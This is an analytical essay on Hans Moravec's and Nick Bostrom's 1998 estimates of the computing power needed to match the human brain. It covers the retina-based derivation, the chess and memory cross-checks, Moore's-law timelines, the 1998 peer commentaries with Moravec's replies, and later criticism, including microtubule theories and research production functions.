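# Moravec's and Bostrom's 1998 papers on computers that match the human brain, with the commentaries, the replies and later criticism

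## Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power

In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, each estimated how fast a computer must run to match the human brain and predicted when such computers would exist. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the figure at 100 trillion instructions per second and expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's number as the lower end of a range and thought the hardware would probably exist before 2025. If the method is sound, predicting when machines could think as well as people depends partly on predicting the price of computing, which has a long and fairly regular record.

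Moravec's paper was the first article in a new periodical, the Journal of Transhumanism. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to extend their lives and abilities. Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the journal in early 1998, and the World Transhumanist Association published it until 2004, according to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*. Bostrom and Pearce had just founded the association, partly to give the movement some academic respectability, as Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* recounts. The journal was later renamed the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Its contents page (Journal of Evolution and Technology, 2003) lists Moravec's paper, dated March 1998, as the only article in volume 1, and a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, dated June, as the only article in volume 2. The journal had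 still published only those two articles that October, when Hanson (1998), its new chief editor, appealed for referees in *Seeking reviewers for J. of Transhumanism*.

Bostrom's paper came out in volume 2 of the International Journal of Futures Studies. People often associate it with that first volume, understandably, because Bostrom was the first editor of the journal that issued that volume and sent Moravec's abstract to the mailing lists on 23 March (Bostrom 1998, *ANNOUNCEMENT*). Sources also differ on when that journal first changed its name. Its own history gives November 2004, but Walker (2001), in *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, writing as editor, told a mailing list in July 2001 that the new name was already in use.

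Moravec measures speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory, so 100 million MIPS is 10^14 steps a second. The unit is imprecise because processors differ in how much one instruction does, but it is good enough for an estimate in powers of ten. Moravec explained in the journal's published exchange with reviewers, Hanson and others (1998), *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, that his ratings of recent machines came from standard benchmark suites, which usually agreed to within a factor of two.

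To estimate when computers will match the human brain, Moravec and Bostrom both rely on Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, noted in 1965 that the density of circuits on a microchip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Bostrom gives this history in a note, where he complains that nobody quite knows which doubling time the law specifies, or whether it refers to density or speed. He proposes using the name for exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. Moravec's evidence is a plot of this kind of growth, showing the MIPS that $1,000 would buy for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, starting with mechanical calculators.

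The dates given so far are only for brain-equivalent hardware, meaning a computer fast enough to do what a brain does, given the right program. Human-level AI requires both the computer and the program, and the computer could exist for decades without the program. Bostrom forecasts both the hardware and the AI. He discusses how researchers might create the software, and argues that superhuman AI will arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

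### From the retina to the whole brain

Because nobody in 1998 could write a program that did the work of a whole brain and then time it, Moravec started with one piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers already knew how to do by computer, and scaled up. He chose the retina, the thin sheet at the back of the eye, which is anatomically part of the brain. It has about 100 million neurons. The last layer of them, the ganglion cells, sends about a million fibres down the optic nerve. Each fibre signals a difference in light across space (an edge) or across time (a movement) in one patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten of these million-point images a second.

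Robot vision programs do something similar with video. They need about 100 instructions to make one edge or motion detection. The rest is multiplication:

- 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions per image
- 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina
- 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's = 100 million MIPS for the brain

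Moravec based the figure of 100 instructions on thirty years of working programs in his own field. A computer could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS, as Carnegie Mellon's self-driving Navlab vehicles had done. For a coarse sense of three-dimensional space, 1,000 MIPS would be adequate. He admits that "the data fades" beyond about 10,000 MIPS.

The extrapolation from retina to brain is much less secure, because it assumes that a cubic millimetre of cortex does about as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. The ratio of brain volume to retina volume is also approximate. Moravec describes a retina under a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is then at least 30,000 times larger. His factor of 100,000 requires a retina with about a third of that maximum volume.

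The estimate also depends on scaling by volume. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, only a thousand times as many as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would give 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of the published figure. An earlier version, described in Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution*, used neuron count and gave 10 trillion operations a second. In his replies to the reviewers, Moravec defended using volume. He argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same material and energy, so natural selection should favour the most computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He conceded that the retina is untypical and that the error could run either way. Because the retina has to be thin and transparent, it may have evolved to be unusually tightly packed, which would make the brain figure too high. But better designs may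 have evolved in the brain, which doesn't have that constraint, and this would make the figure too low. The reviewers commented more on this step than on any other part of the derivation.

Spread over 100 billion neurons, 100 million MIPS comes to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. Moravec says this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for a very efficient program that reproduces what a group of a thousand neurons does together, without simulating each cell. Moravec therefore assumes that programmers will find such shortcuts for the whole brain, as they had for edge detection. Dropping that assumption gives Bostrom's upper figure, which is a thousand times higher.

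### Two cross-checks, memory and chess

Moravec offers two pieces of independent support for his estimate, the first of which concerns memory. Most of what a brain stores seems to lie in its synapses, the junctions between neurons, and he counts 100 trillion synapses. If each holds one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for every MIPS. Computers had kept the same proportion throughout their history, from the first electronic machines, with a few thousand bytes and a few thousand calculations a second, to the supercomputers of the 1990s.

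It is unclear how strongly this match supports the estimate. Moravec assumes one byte per synapse ("lets say one byte's worth"), and the constant ratio of memory to speed in computers reflects what buyers want. A machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its memory, which suits a person waiting at a desk. Apple's 1984 Macintosh seemed fast with an eighth of a megabyte and intolerably slow with four megabytes on the same half-MIPS processor. Moravec also lists machines that depart widely from the ratio, such as audio processors and time-lapse security cameras. At most, the memory figure shows that a brain of 100 million MIPS would have a ratio of memory to speed typical of computers.

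Moravec's second check was the May 1997 chess match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and a chess program on an ordinary computer uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated the machine at about 3 million MIPS, but only for playing chess. That is 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to "the strange problems of chess" with an efficiency of 1/30, and concluded that the two players' similar strength at chess supports the retina estimate.

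The comparison with Deep Blue gives Moravec's brain estimate very little support. Nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The fraction 1/30 is just Deep Blue's rating divided by the brain estimate, and 1/3 or 1/3,000 would have sounded just as plausible. Deep Blue's rating is also uncertain. In *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, gives 480 chips where Moravec has 256, and up to 40,000 instructions per position, which works out to about 8 million MIPS, or 1/12 of a brain.

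The answer also depends on the chess program. The experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) pitted a modern program, Stockfish 8, against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs, over 10,000 simulated matches. Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, a speed within the range of a 1994 desktop computer. By Moravec's reasoning, Kasparov would then have been playing with less than a millionth of his brain's computing power. Deep Blue's speed shows how much computation the chess algorithms of 1997 needed, not how much a brain performs.

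### The thousand-dollar condition

Moravec estimated that the fastest supercomputers of 1998, at a few million MIPS, were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, and that their successors ten years later would be more than fast enough. He expected humanlike machines later than that, because such supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and he saw no reason for anyone to use one to imitate a single human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than people, for example when the computer serving as the brain cost about $1,000. Bostrom's main calculation has no such price condition, which accounts for much of the difference between their dates.

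The computation available at a given cost rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. By Moravec's account, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and apparently every 12 months by the late 1990s. He wrote that "at the present rate" computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. Later in the paper, he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS "before 2030".

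Moravec does not print the calculation behind those dates, so the rough one here uses his figures but is not his own. He states that in 1990 a low-end personal computer gave 1 MIPS for $1,000. Going from 1 MIPS to 100 million MIPS takes about 26.6 doublings, since 2^26.6 is roughly 10^8.

| Doubling time | Years needed from 1990 | $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS in about |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 26.6 | 2017 |
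| 18 months | 39.9 | 2030 |
| 24 months | 53.2 | 2043 |

The forecast is therefore a little more cautious than it looks, since a strict reading of "the present rate" gives 2017. For the date to fall in the 2020s, the doubling time since 1990 has to average between about 13.5 and 18 months. Moravec had thus left room for progress to slow to the pace of the 1980s, though not to the pace of the decades before that. The table also shows that the forecast is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain needs ten times more computing than he thought, the date slips by 3.3 doublings, which is five years at 18 months each. If the doubling time is two years instead of one, the date slips by 26 years.

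Much therefore depends on his reasons for expecting chips to keep improving, and the main one is historical. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers published many articles explaining why progress would soon end: the details were approaching the wavelength of the light that printed them, stray atoms would ruin the smallest components, and the chips would overheat. Manufacturers then solved these problems one after another, often with methods that had sat in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. Moravec took the same view of the worries published in 1996, that a new factory cost a billion dollars and that transistors would soon be so small that electrons leaked out of them. He answered the first by arguing that cheaper factories could make the same circuits, in smaller quantities and at a higher unit price,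 so the giant plants were a sign of fierce competition. He answered the second by arguing that new kinds of switch, single-electron transistors and quantum dots, use the wave behaviour of electrons that spoils ordinary transistors, and work better as they shrink.

Moravec's evidence is weaker for the later part of his forecast. Prototype chips in company laboratories convinced him that existing techniques would last another decade and yield chips of over 100,000 MIPS. That is still a thousandth of his figure for the brain, so matching it would take ten more doublings. For those, he relied on devices that researchers had run mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero. Engineers had beaten earlier limits, which was a fair reason to distrust the next warning of one but could not establish a rate of progress for the 2010s and 2020s.

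### Why AI had seemed to stand still

Moravec knew that many colleagues would doubt the forecast. After half a century of work, computers had barely matched insects, and many long-time AI researchers found a wait of a few centuries more believable than one of a few decades. His reply, the paper's second thesis, connects the forecast about hardware to one about intelligence. He argued that AI had hardly advanced for thirty of those fifty years, rather than advancing slowly throughout, because its programs were confined to computers of about 1 MIPS. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, but AI researchers had access to almost none of that increase.

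The power available to AI programs stayed at roughly 1 MIPS from the mid-1960s through the 1980s, mostly because budgets shrank about as fast as computers got cheaper. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, traces the decline from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $1 million ones in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. Another reason was that some of the field's founders, including John McCarthy, did not believe more power was necessary and taught their students accordingly.

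After 1990, improvements in hardware went into faster machines rather than lower prices, and the power available to individual AI programs doubled yearly, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec credits this growth with a sudden run of successes. Programs that read printed text had relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters when computers ran at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. Robots drove across the country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and settled a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to resolve for sixty years.

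Chess is Moravec's best evidence here, and it supports this claim much better than it supported his brain figure, because it comes close to a control group. Computer companies wanted publicity, so they lent chess programmers their fastest machines throughout the decades when other AI researchers had little computing power. Chess programs kept improving, from a rating of 800 in 1956, which Moravec labels "infant", to over 2700 in 1997, as the number of move sequences they could explore rose ten-million-fold.

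However, this correlation comes from tasks that obviously need a lot of computing, and Hanson immediately objected that other branches of AI might be limited by a lack of knowledge rather than computing power. Moravec replied that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the time, but granted that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received far more powerful computers.

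Moravec allowed two decades or more between the $1,000 computer of the 2020s, which would have the necessary hardware, and a machine that could do everything a person can. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. At the present rate, he wrote, the water would cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he gave nearly the same date, 2050, for robots with brains of 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence.

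## The commentaries on Moravec's paper and the replies

Seven people commented on Moravec's paper, and the journal posted their notes on one web page with his answers in between. The notes read like emails, and Moravec answered most of them within a day. Anders Sandberg wrote first, on 10 March 1998, and his note resembles a referee's report, with factual corrections and requests for more references. Hanson wrote on 18 March, Dan Clemmensen (a systems architect at the Netrix Corporation) on 21 March, and Paul Hughes on 22 March, all before Bostrom announced the issue on 23 March. Wlodzislaw Duch (of the computational intelligence laboratory at Nicholas Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland) and David Villa followed in April. D. Lloyd Jarmusch wrote last, on 7 March 1999, to ask how to achieve "virtual immortality", and the journal printed no reply.

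Hanson said the paper had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI, but complained that it read like a chapter of a popular book and did not anticipate objections. Moravec agreed that it was a popular chapter. He wrote that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them" and preferred to let others defend them.

### The brain figure

Sandberg called the brain estimates "fairly robust" but gave several reasons to doubt them. The retina is highly optimised and repetitive, so it may be a poor sample of the brain. It also has to be flat to work, which lengthens the distances signals travel, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power.

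Sandberg also thought that Moravec had made a trivial slip in scaling up from the retina to the brain. He argued that tissues differ too much in structure for a comparison of volumes to mean anything, so one should count neurons. By that count, the brain, with 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, is 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina, while Moravec had used a ratio of 100,000. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS might be "one or two orders of magnitude too small". But a smaller ratio lowers the estimate, since multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS. On Sandberg's premises, Moravec's figure was therefore ten to a hundred times too large. Moravec did not mention Sandberg's mistake in his reply.

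Sandberg's second calculation does point upwards. It starts from cortical columns, small groups of neurons that he took to act together as single units of thought:

- 30 billion cortical neurons ÷ 100 neurons per column = about 10^8 columns
- 10^8 columns, each linked to 1% of the others = 10^14 links
- 10^14 links × 100 spikes (nerve pulses) per second = 10^16 events per second
- 10^16 events × 1 instruction each = 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure

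This result is very sensitive to its inputs. The first line gives 3 × 10^8 columns, and rounding this down to 10^8 lowers the answer ninefold, because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. The size of a column matters even more. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long review of such estimates, Carlsmith (2020) notes that researchers dispute what a column is, and cites a figure of 1,000 to 10,000 cells. Using 1,000 neurons per column and keeping Sandberg's other numbers reduces his answer a hundredfold, to exactly Moravec's 100 million MIPS.

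The spike rate is uncertain too. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second for each neuron and strongly doubts an average of 100. Sandberg didn't say whether his figure of 100 spikes per second was the rate of a single neuron or the combined output of a column of 100 neurons. If it was for a single neuron, Carlsmith's lower rates reduce Sandberg's total to between 10 million and 100 million MIPS. If it was for a column, it is at the top of the plausible range.

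Moravec objected more generally to this kind of sum, because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful work, depending on how the parts are arranged. He wrote that "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". Carlsmith gives an example that supports him. Someone who did not understand the V100 graphics chip might count one operation per transistor per clock tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The chip performs about 10^14, some 200,000 times fewer. Even so, Carlsmith gives retina-based estimates less weight than estimates built up from neurons and synapses, partly for Sandberg's reason, that the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

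Moravec's defence of scaling by volume assumed that two small neurons need no more resources than one twice the size. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, tested something close to that assumption by dividing the brain's glucose use by its number of neurons in six species of rodents and primates, including humans. Glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%, although neuron density varied threefold, and it showed no relation to neuron size. Two small neurons therefore seem to need about twice the energy of one large one, contrary to Moravec's assumption.

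That weakens the case for using volume, but it doesn't establish that counting neurons is better. Herculano-Houzel found that energy use per neuron is constant across species within the same structure but differs greatly between structures. A neuron in the cerebral cortex uses nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, the densely packed region at the back of the brain. If energy use is any guide to how much a neuron does, retinal and cortical neurons may not be equivalent either. Sandberg's objection leaves Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS uncertain by at least a factor of a hundred. If the alternative is a simple count of cells, most of that range probably lies below his figure.

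### Microtubules

Hughes asked why Moravec and others still treated the neuron as an on/off switch. Each neuron contains a skeleton of microtubules, which are fine protein tubes, and Hughes thought their complexity and their influence on chemical signalling cast great doubt on such a simple picture. He wrote that if the microtubules play a vital part in the brain's computing, Moravec would have to raise his figures for speed and memory at least a hundredfold.

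Moravec replied that his method starts from what the whole retina accomplishes, not from neurons, and estimates what computer could do the same. Whatever happens inside the cells, including in microtubules, has already contributed to that output. This is a good answer, and it shows the main advantage of the retina estimate over Sandberg's columns, which would need a new term for every newly discovered mechanism. The answer fails only if the retina does more than anyone suspects, as Moravec acknowledged, or if microtubules do much more computing in the cortex than in the retina. Hughes had not argued for either possibility.

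Duch rejected the premise because he, like almost all other physicists, saw no evidence that microtubules had anything to do with computation in the brain. He also said that neuroscientists modelled the neuron with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, not as a switch. These equations describe how electric currents flow across the cell's membrane, and they matched the behaviour of neurons in the laboratory very well. Microtubules also occur in every cell that has a nucleus, so Duch asked why our minds depend so much on our brains. He suggested that anyone who believed in microtubule computing should first use it to explain the behaviour of the paramecium, a single-celled organism, and prove the explanation by experiment.

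One of the web pages Hughes recommended connected microtubules with quantum physics, and that version of the idea has lasted longest. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum states in microtubules give rise to consciousness. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), Tegmark calculated that these states would last at most 10^-13 seconds, whereas the processes involved in thinking take a thousandth to a tenth of a second. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński disputed his assumptions in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*. Their corrections gave 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, and including the protective effects of ordered water and gel around the tubes raised this to a hundredth or a tenth of a second.

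Experiments have since given the hypothesis some support, though not for quantum states lasting that long. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, describe a microtubule quantum state that lasted about 10^-8 seconds, and a study in which rats were harder to anaesthetise after being given a drug that stabilises microtubules. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, takes the anaesthesia results as evidence for the theory. But most of the quantum measurements come from preparations outside the living brain, and *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* reports that no one has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living animal. All of this work concerns consciousness. Hughes needed microtubules to perform a hundred times more computation than the retina estimate allows, and an effect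 on anaesthesia would not show that they do.

### Whether computing power sets the pace of AI

Moravec blamed the slow progress of AI on thirty years of 1-MIPS computers. Hanson asked whose computers he meant. If progress depends on the speed of the median researcher's computer, Hanson argued, then giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest could greatly speed it up. If it depends on the fastest computer available to anyone in the field, then Moravec needed to show that even the fastest had stayed at 1 MIPS. But Hanson believed that AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

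In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at the manufacturer trying to run his robot-mapping program on one of these machines, a model with 4,096 processors that several AI laboratories had been given. He tried half a dozen arrangements but never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the 20 MIPS of the workstation on his desk, because the processors were slow to pass data to one another. Moravec reports that other users had the same experience and that the machines sat mostly idle. This answers half of Hanson's question fairly well, since the machine with the highest rated speed was not much faster in practice for a program like Moravec's.

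Moravec conceded more on the median. Taking the equipment from 99% of AI sites and giving it to the other 1% would have made individual computers a hundred times more powerful, equivalent to about seven years of progress in hardware. But he guessed that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the favoured 1% would be better off even after such a cut, and asked whether Moravec endorsed the plan. Moravec replied by limiting his "pacing factor" claim to present circumstances, and gave "100 Teraops dumped on a few researchers overnight" as an exception. A hundred teraops is 10^14 operations a second, his figure for the brain, so he was conceding that researchers who suddenly received brain-equivalent hardware would still lack something else.

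Four days later Moravec offered a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, the cost of computing halves every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. That is a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings, so researchers with ordinary workstations reach full AI in year 20. He then considered cases in which progressively more researchers are fired and those who remain get faster machines. The total costs below follow from his prices, though he stated only the first.

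| Researchers | Yearly computer cost for each | Total yearly cost | Full AI possible in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $200 million | year 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | $150 million | year 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | $112.5 million | year 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | $101 million | year 14 |

In every row, the computers cost a total of $100 million a year. The scenarios divide this fixed budget among fewer people, and even firing 99% of the field brings the date forward by only six years. The money saved on salaries goes unspent. Adding it to the computer budget could at most double that budget, which would bring the date forward by one more year.

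Each date also assumes that the remaining researchers make all the necessary discoveries in time, and Moravec did not believe that ten people could. He thought AI was repeating the evolution of the nervous system by trial and error, about ten million times faster, because hundreds of thousands of workers each made small contributions and occasionally a large one. Much of that was luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He believed the search was feasible because evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than 10^18 survival experiments, including failures. No workforce could run that many by hand, so his argument holds only if engineers need far fewer attempts than evolution did.

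Hanson called this the start of a model. To complete it, Moravec would have to say how many trials were necessary, what each one cost, and how their number depended on the number of researchers. A production function, as economists call it, would be better still. This formula would give the rate of successful trials for any combination of computing speed and researchers, and could be used to work out the best plan. Hanson added that if large numbers of workers did not get in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. The journal printed no reply.

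Economists and AI researchers have since estimated such functions. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits such a function to five decades of AI research. Output is proportional to C^0.2 × L^0.8, where C is computing resources and L is research labour, so doubling the computing raises output by 15% and doubling the labour raises it by 74%. Total computing is the same in all four of Moravec's scenarios, so by this formula firing half the researchers would reduce output by 43%, and the ten researchers left in the last scenario would produce about a fortieth of what the original thousand did. These results are much closer to Hanson's view than to Moravec's. But a smooth formula cannot represent Moravec's claim that below some threshold of speed the right program will not run at all, however many people work on it.

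More recent work has not settled how far computing and research labour can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that they are strong substitutes in its main model, but hardly substitutes at all in an alternative model that allows for the growing size of the experiments leading laboratories need to run. Moravec's pacing factor makes more sense in the second model, where extra researchers achieve little without more computing.

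### Knowledge and structure

Hanson's other objection was harder for Moravec to answer. Programs for chess and for recognizing images, speech and handwriting had all improved with faster computers, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much knowledge a program contained, and Hanson saw no particular reason why progress on those problems should follow computer speed.

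Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" by trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought, when most of our intuition is unconscious and requires both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the acquisition of that knowledge. Moravec never answered this, but he allowed that bigger AI systems would need much more "experimentation and data gathering" than anyone had yet attempted. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would provide it, since a robot has to get its information from the physical world and cannot leave the hard parts to a human user.

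Moravec's own paper contained the start of a better answer, because it described programs that learned from examples once computers were fast enough. According to Moravec, Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. In such cases computing power does produce knowledge. But the recordings came from thousands of volunteers, and a faster processor would not have collected them any sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats data, labour and several uses of computing as separate possible bottlenecks.

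Duch made a similar complaint in April. The Fifth Generation project, Japan's large state programme of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but achieved little. Duch listed problems that speed alone would not solve: representing complex knowledge, building the huge stores of facts behind common sense, handling time and space, and giving a machine a body to learn with. Chess was a relatively simple case, he wrote, because searching through possible moves achieves a lot. The board game Go was much more complex, and everyday thinking was more complex still. He did not see copying the brain as a short cut either, because accurate simulations could handle only a few neurons and crude ones did not do the same job.

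Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. He wrote that a human brain is only about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, while AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times weaker than a human brain. By Herculano-Houzel's counts, the human brain has 1,213 times as many neurons as the mouse's and 3,627 times the mass, so his figure was roughly right for the number of neurons but too low for size, the measure he preferred. By mass, a mouse's brain would be worth nearly 30,000 MIPS on his scale, so the gap between the researchers' 1-MIPS computers and a mouse's brain was larger than the gap between a mouse's brain and a human's.

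That is a vivid argument for the importance of scale, but Duch had already granted that speed was necessary and denied only that it was enough. Moravec also relied on evolution, which shows that a path to intelligence exists in small steps, each useful in itself, and on the progress of robots. In the 1980s they could not reliably cross a room, and by 1998 they drove across the country with the computing power of an insect. He expected them to move and perceive as well as lizards by 2010. Go later supported Moravec's case more than Duch's example had suggested. Carlsmith notes that DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero trained on about five million games against itself. At least in Go, then, computing could supply the experience as well as the speed, though common sense has no comparable rulebook for a program to practise with.

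### Special hardware and crash programmes

Moravec's forecast was for general-purpose computers. Clemmensen accepted that special hardware had usually been more trouble than it was worth, because ordinary processors caught up by the time anyone had learned to use it, but he thought Deep Blue might be an exception worth copying. Deep Blue's chess circuits were fixed, but manufacturers such as Xilinx and Altera already sold chips whose circuits a programmer could rearrange. Clemmensen guessed that one $20 chip could hold one of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators. By his estimate, an engineer could add Deep Blue's power to a good desktop computer for under $6,000 and reprogram it for other tasks. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI was already available and the rest was "merely" programming.

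The conclusion doesn't follow even from his own numbers. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of a brain's power, so matching a brain would take 30 such sets of chips, at about $150,000. That rating also applied only to chess, and Moravec put the same machine at 1,000 MIPS for general purposes. Rearrangeable chips would approach the higher figure only on problems that, like evaluating chess positions, break down into many small, identical calculations, and nobody knew whether thinking was such a problem.

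Moravec nevertheless accepted the point, and mentioned the graphics hardware that was beginning to assist ordinary processors. He suspected that the advantage would not last. Motorola was giving up hardware modems because computers of several hundred MIPS could do the work in software. Clemmensen replied that this was half of a cycle in which processors take over one job and hardware designers move on to a harder one, and that the new, faster modems again needed special chips.

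Villa disputed Moravec's claim that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one human, and gave at least two good reasons to do it. One was to prove to doubters such as Penrose that it could be done. Governments, Villa argued, spent far more than that on testing one theory of particle physics against another. The other was that if $20 million came close to human intelligence, $30 million or $40 million might go beyond it, and the resulting mind could help to design cheaper and more powerful successors.

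Moravec answered that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, since a computer of that kind needs continual support, and that too few people thought AI plausible or necessary. He said atomic physics had been an oddball interest with little funding until the atomic bomb. In the 1960s governments had paid generously for automatic translation and, in the Soviet Union, for computer management of the economy, but money could not make up for the shortage of computing power at the time. Computers were improving exponentially while money bought only linear gains, so Moravec was happy to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020" without a crash programme. In his paper, he had given a later date, putting even the affordable hardware in the 2020s.

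The argument for waiting depends on how fast computers improve. If their power doubles every year, a budget a hundred times larger saves less than seven years, but if it doubles every 18 months, the same increase saves ten. The argument also does not answer Villa's second reason. Moravec explained why nobody would pay for a machine that could improve on itself, but he did not dispute that such a machine would be worth far more than the human it replaced.

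## Bostrom's forecast and the 2003 exchange with critics

Villa had asked Moravec why nobody would pay for a supercomputer that could think. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom assumed that somebody would pay for one, and estimated when the world's fastest computer, whatever its price, would match the human brain. An early version of the paper, Bostrom (1997), already gave the same figures and dates in December 1997.

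### The upper and lower figures

For his upper figure, Bostrom counted the signals that pass between neurons:

- 10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each = 5 × 10^14 synapses
- 5 × 10^14 synapses × 100 signals per second = 5 × 10^16 signals per second
- 5 × 10^16 signals × 5 bits each = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

Bostrom gave the result as 10^17 ops, which rounds it down and treats one bit as one operation, without explanation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

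The weakest input is the 100 signals per second. At the average rates that Carlsmith uses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same multiplication gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15, much closer to Moravec's figure. Bostrom considered a correction in the other direction, because if the exact timing of signals matters, a simulation might have to advance in steps of one millisecond instead of ten. That would raise his estimate tenfold and delay the hardware by three to five years. He kept his original estimate because he suspected that his other inputs were too high.

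The lower figure, 10^14 ops, is Moravec's retina estimate. Bostrom describes it as the computing equivalent of one neuron multiplied by the number of neurons in the brain, but Moravec scaled by volume. Scaling by neuron count would have given only 10^12 ops, which the fastest supercomputer of 1997 had already passed. Bostrom also thought that Moravec's figure was, if anything, too high. He expected more redundancy in the cortex than in the retina, because detecting edges is a simple task that evolution has probably optimised. Sandberg had also started from the premise that the retina is highly optimised, and concluded that it was a poor sample.

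The upper figure includes none of the shortcuts that Moravec assumed for groups of neurons. Bostrom expected that anyone who understood the brain well enough to simulate it would also find such shortcuts. But he noticed that engineers might find them only after building a whole brain neuron by neuron. In that case they would need the larger computer first, and the shortcuts would come after human-level AI already existed. This possibility weakens the case for his earliest dates.

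### From the figures to the dates

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Bostrom assumed that this speed would double every 12 or 18 months, but his paper leaves out the rest of the calculation, which is as follows.

| Speed required | Doublings needed | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
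| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | start of 2014 | start of 2022 | not given separately |
| 2.5 × 10^17 ops | 17.3 | spring 2015 | start of 2024 | 2015 to 2024 |

He evidently used the unrounded product for the upper figure, and his date of 2008 is about a year later than his assumptions imply. The choice of doubling time matters much more than either discrepancy, since it moves the upper date by nine years.

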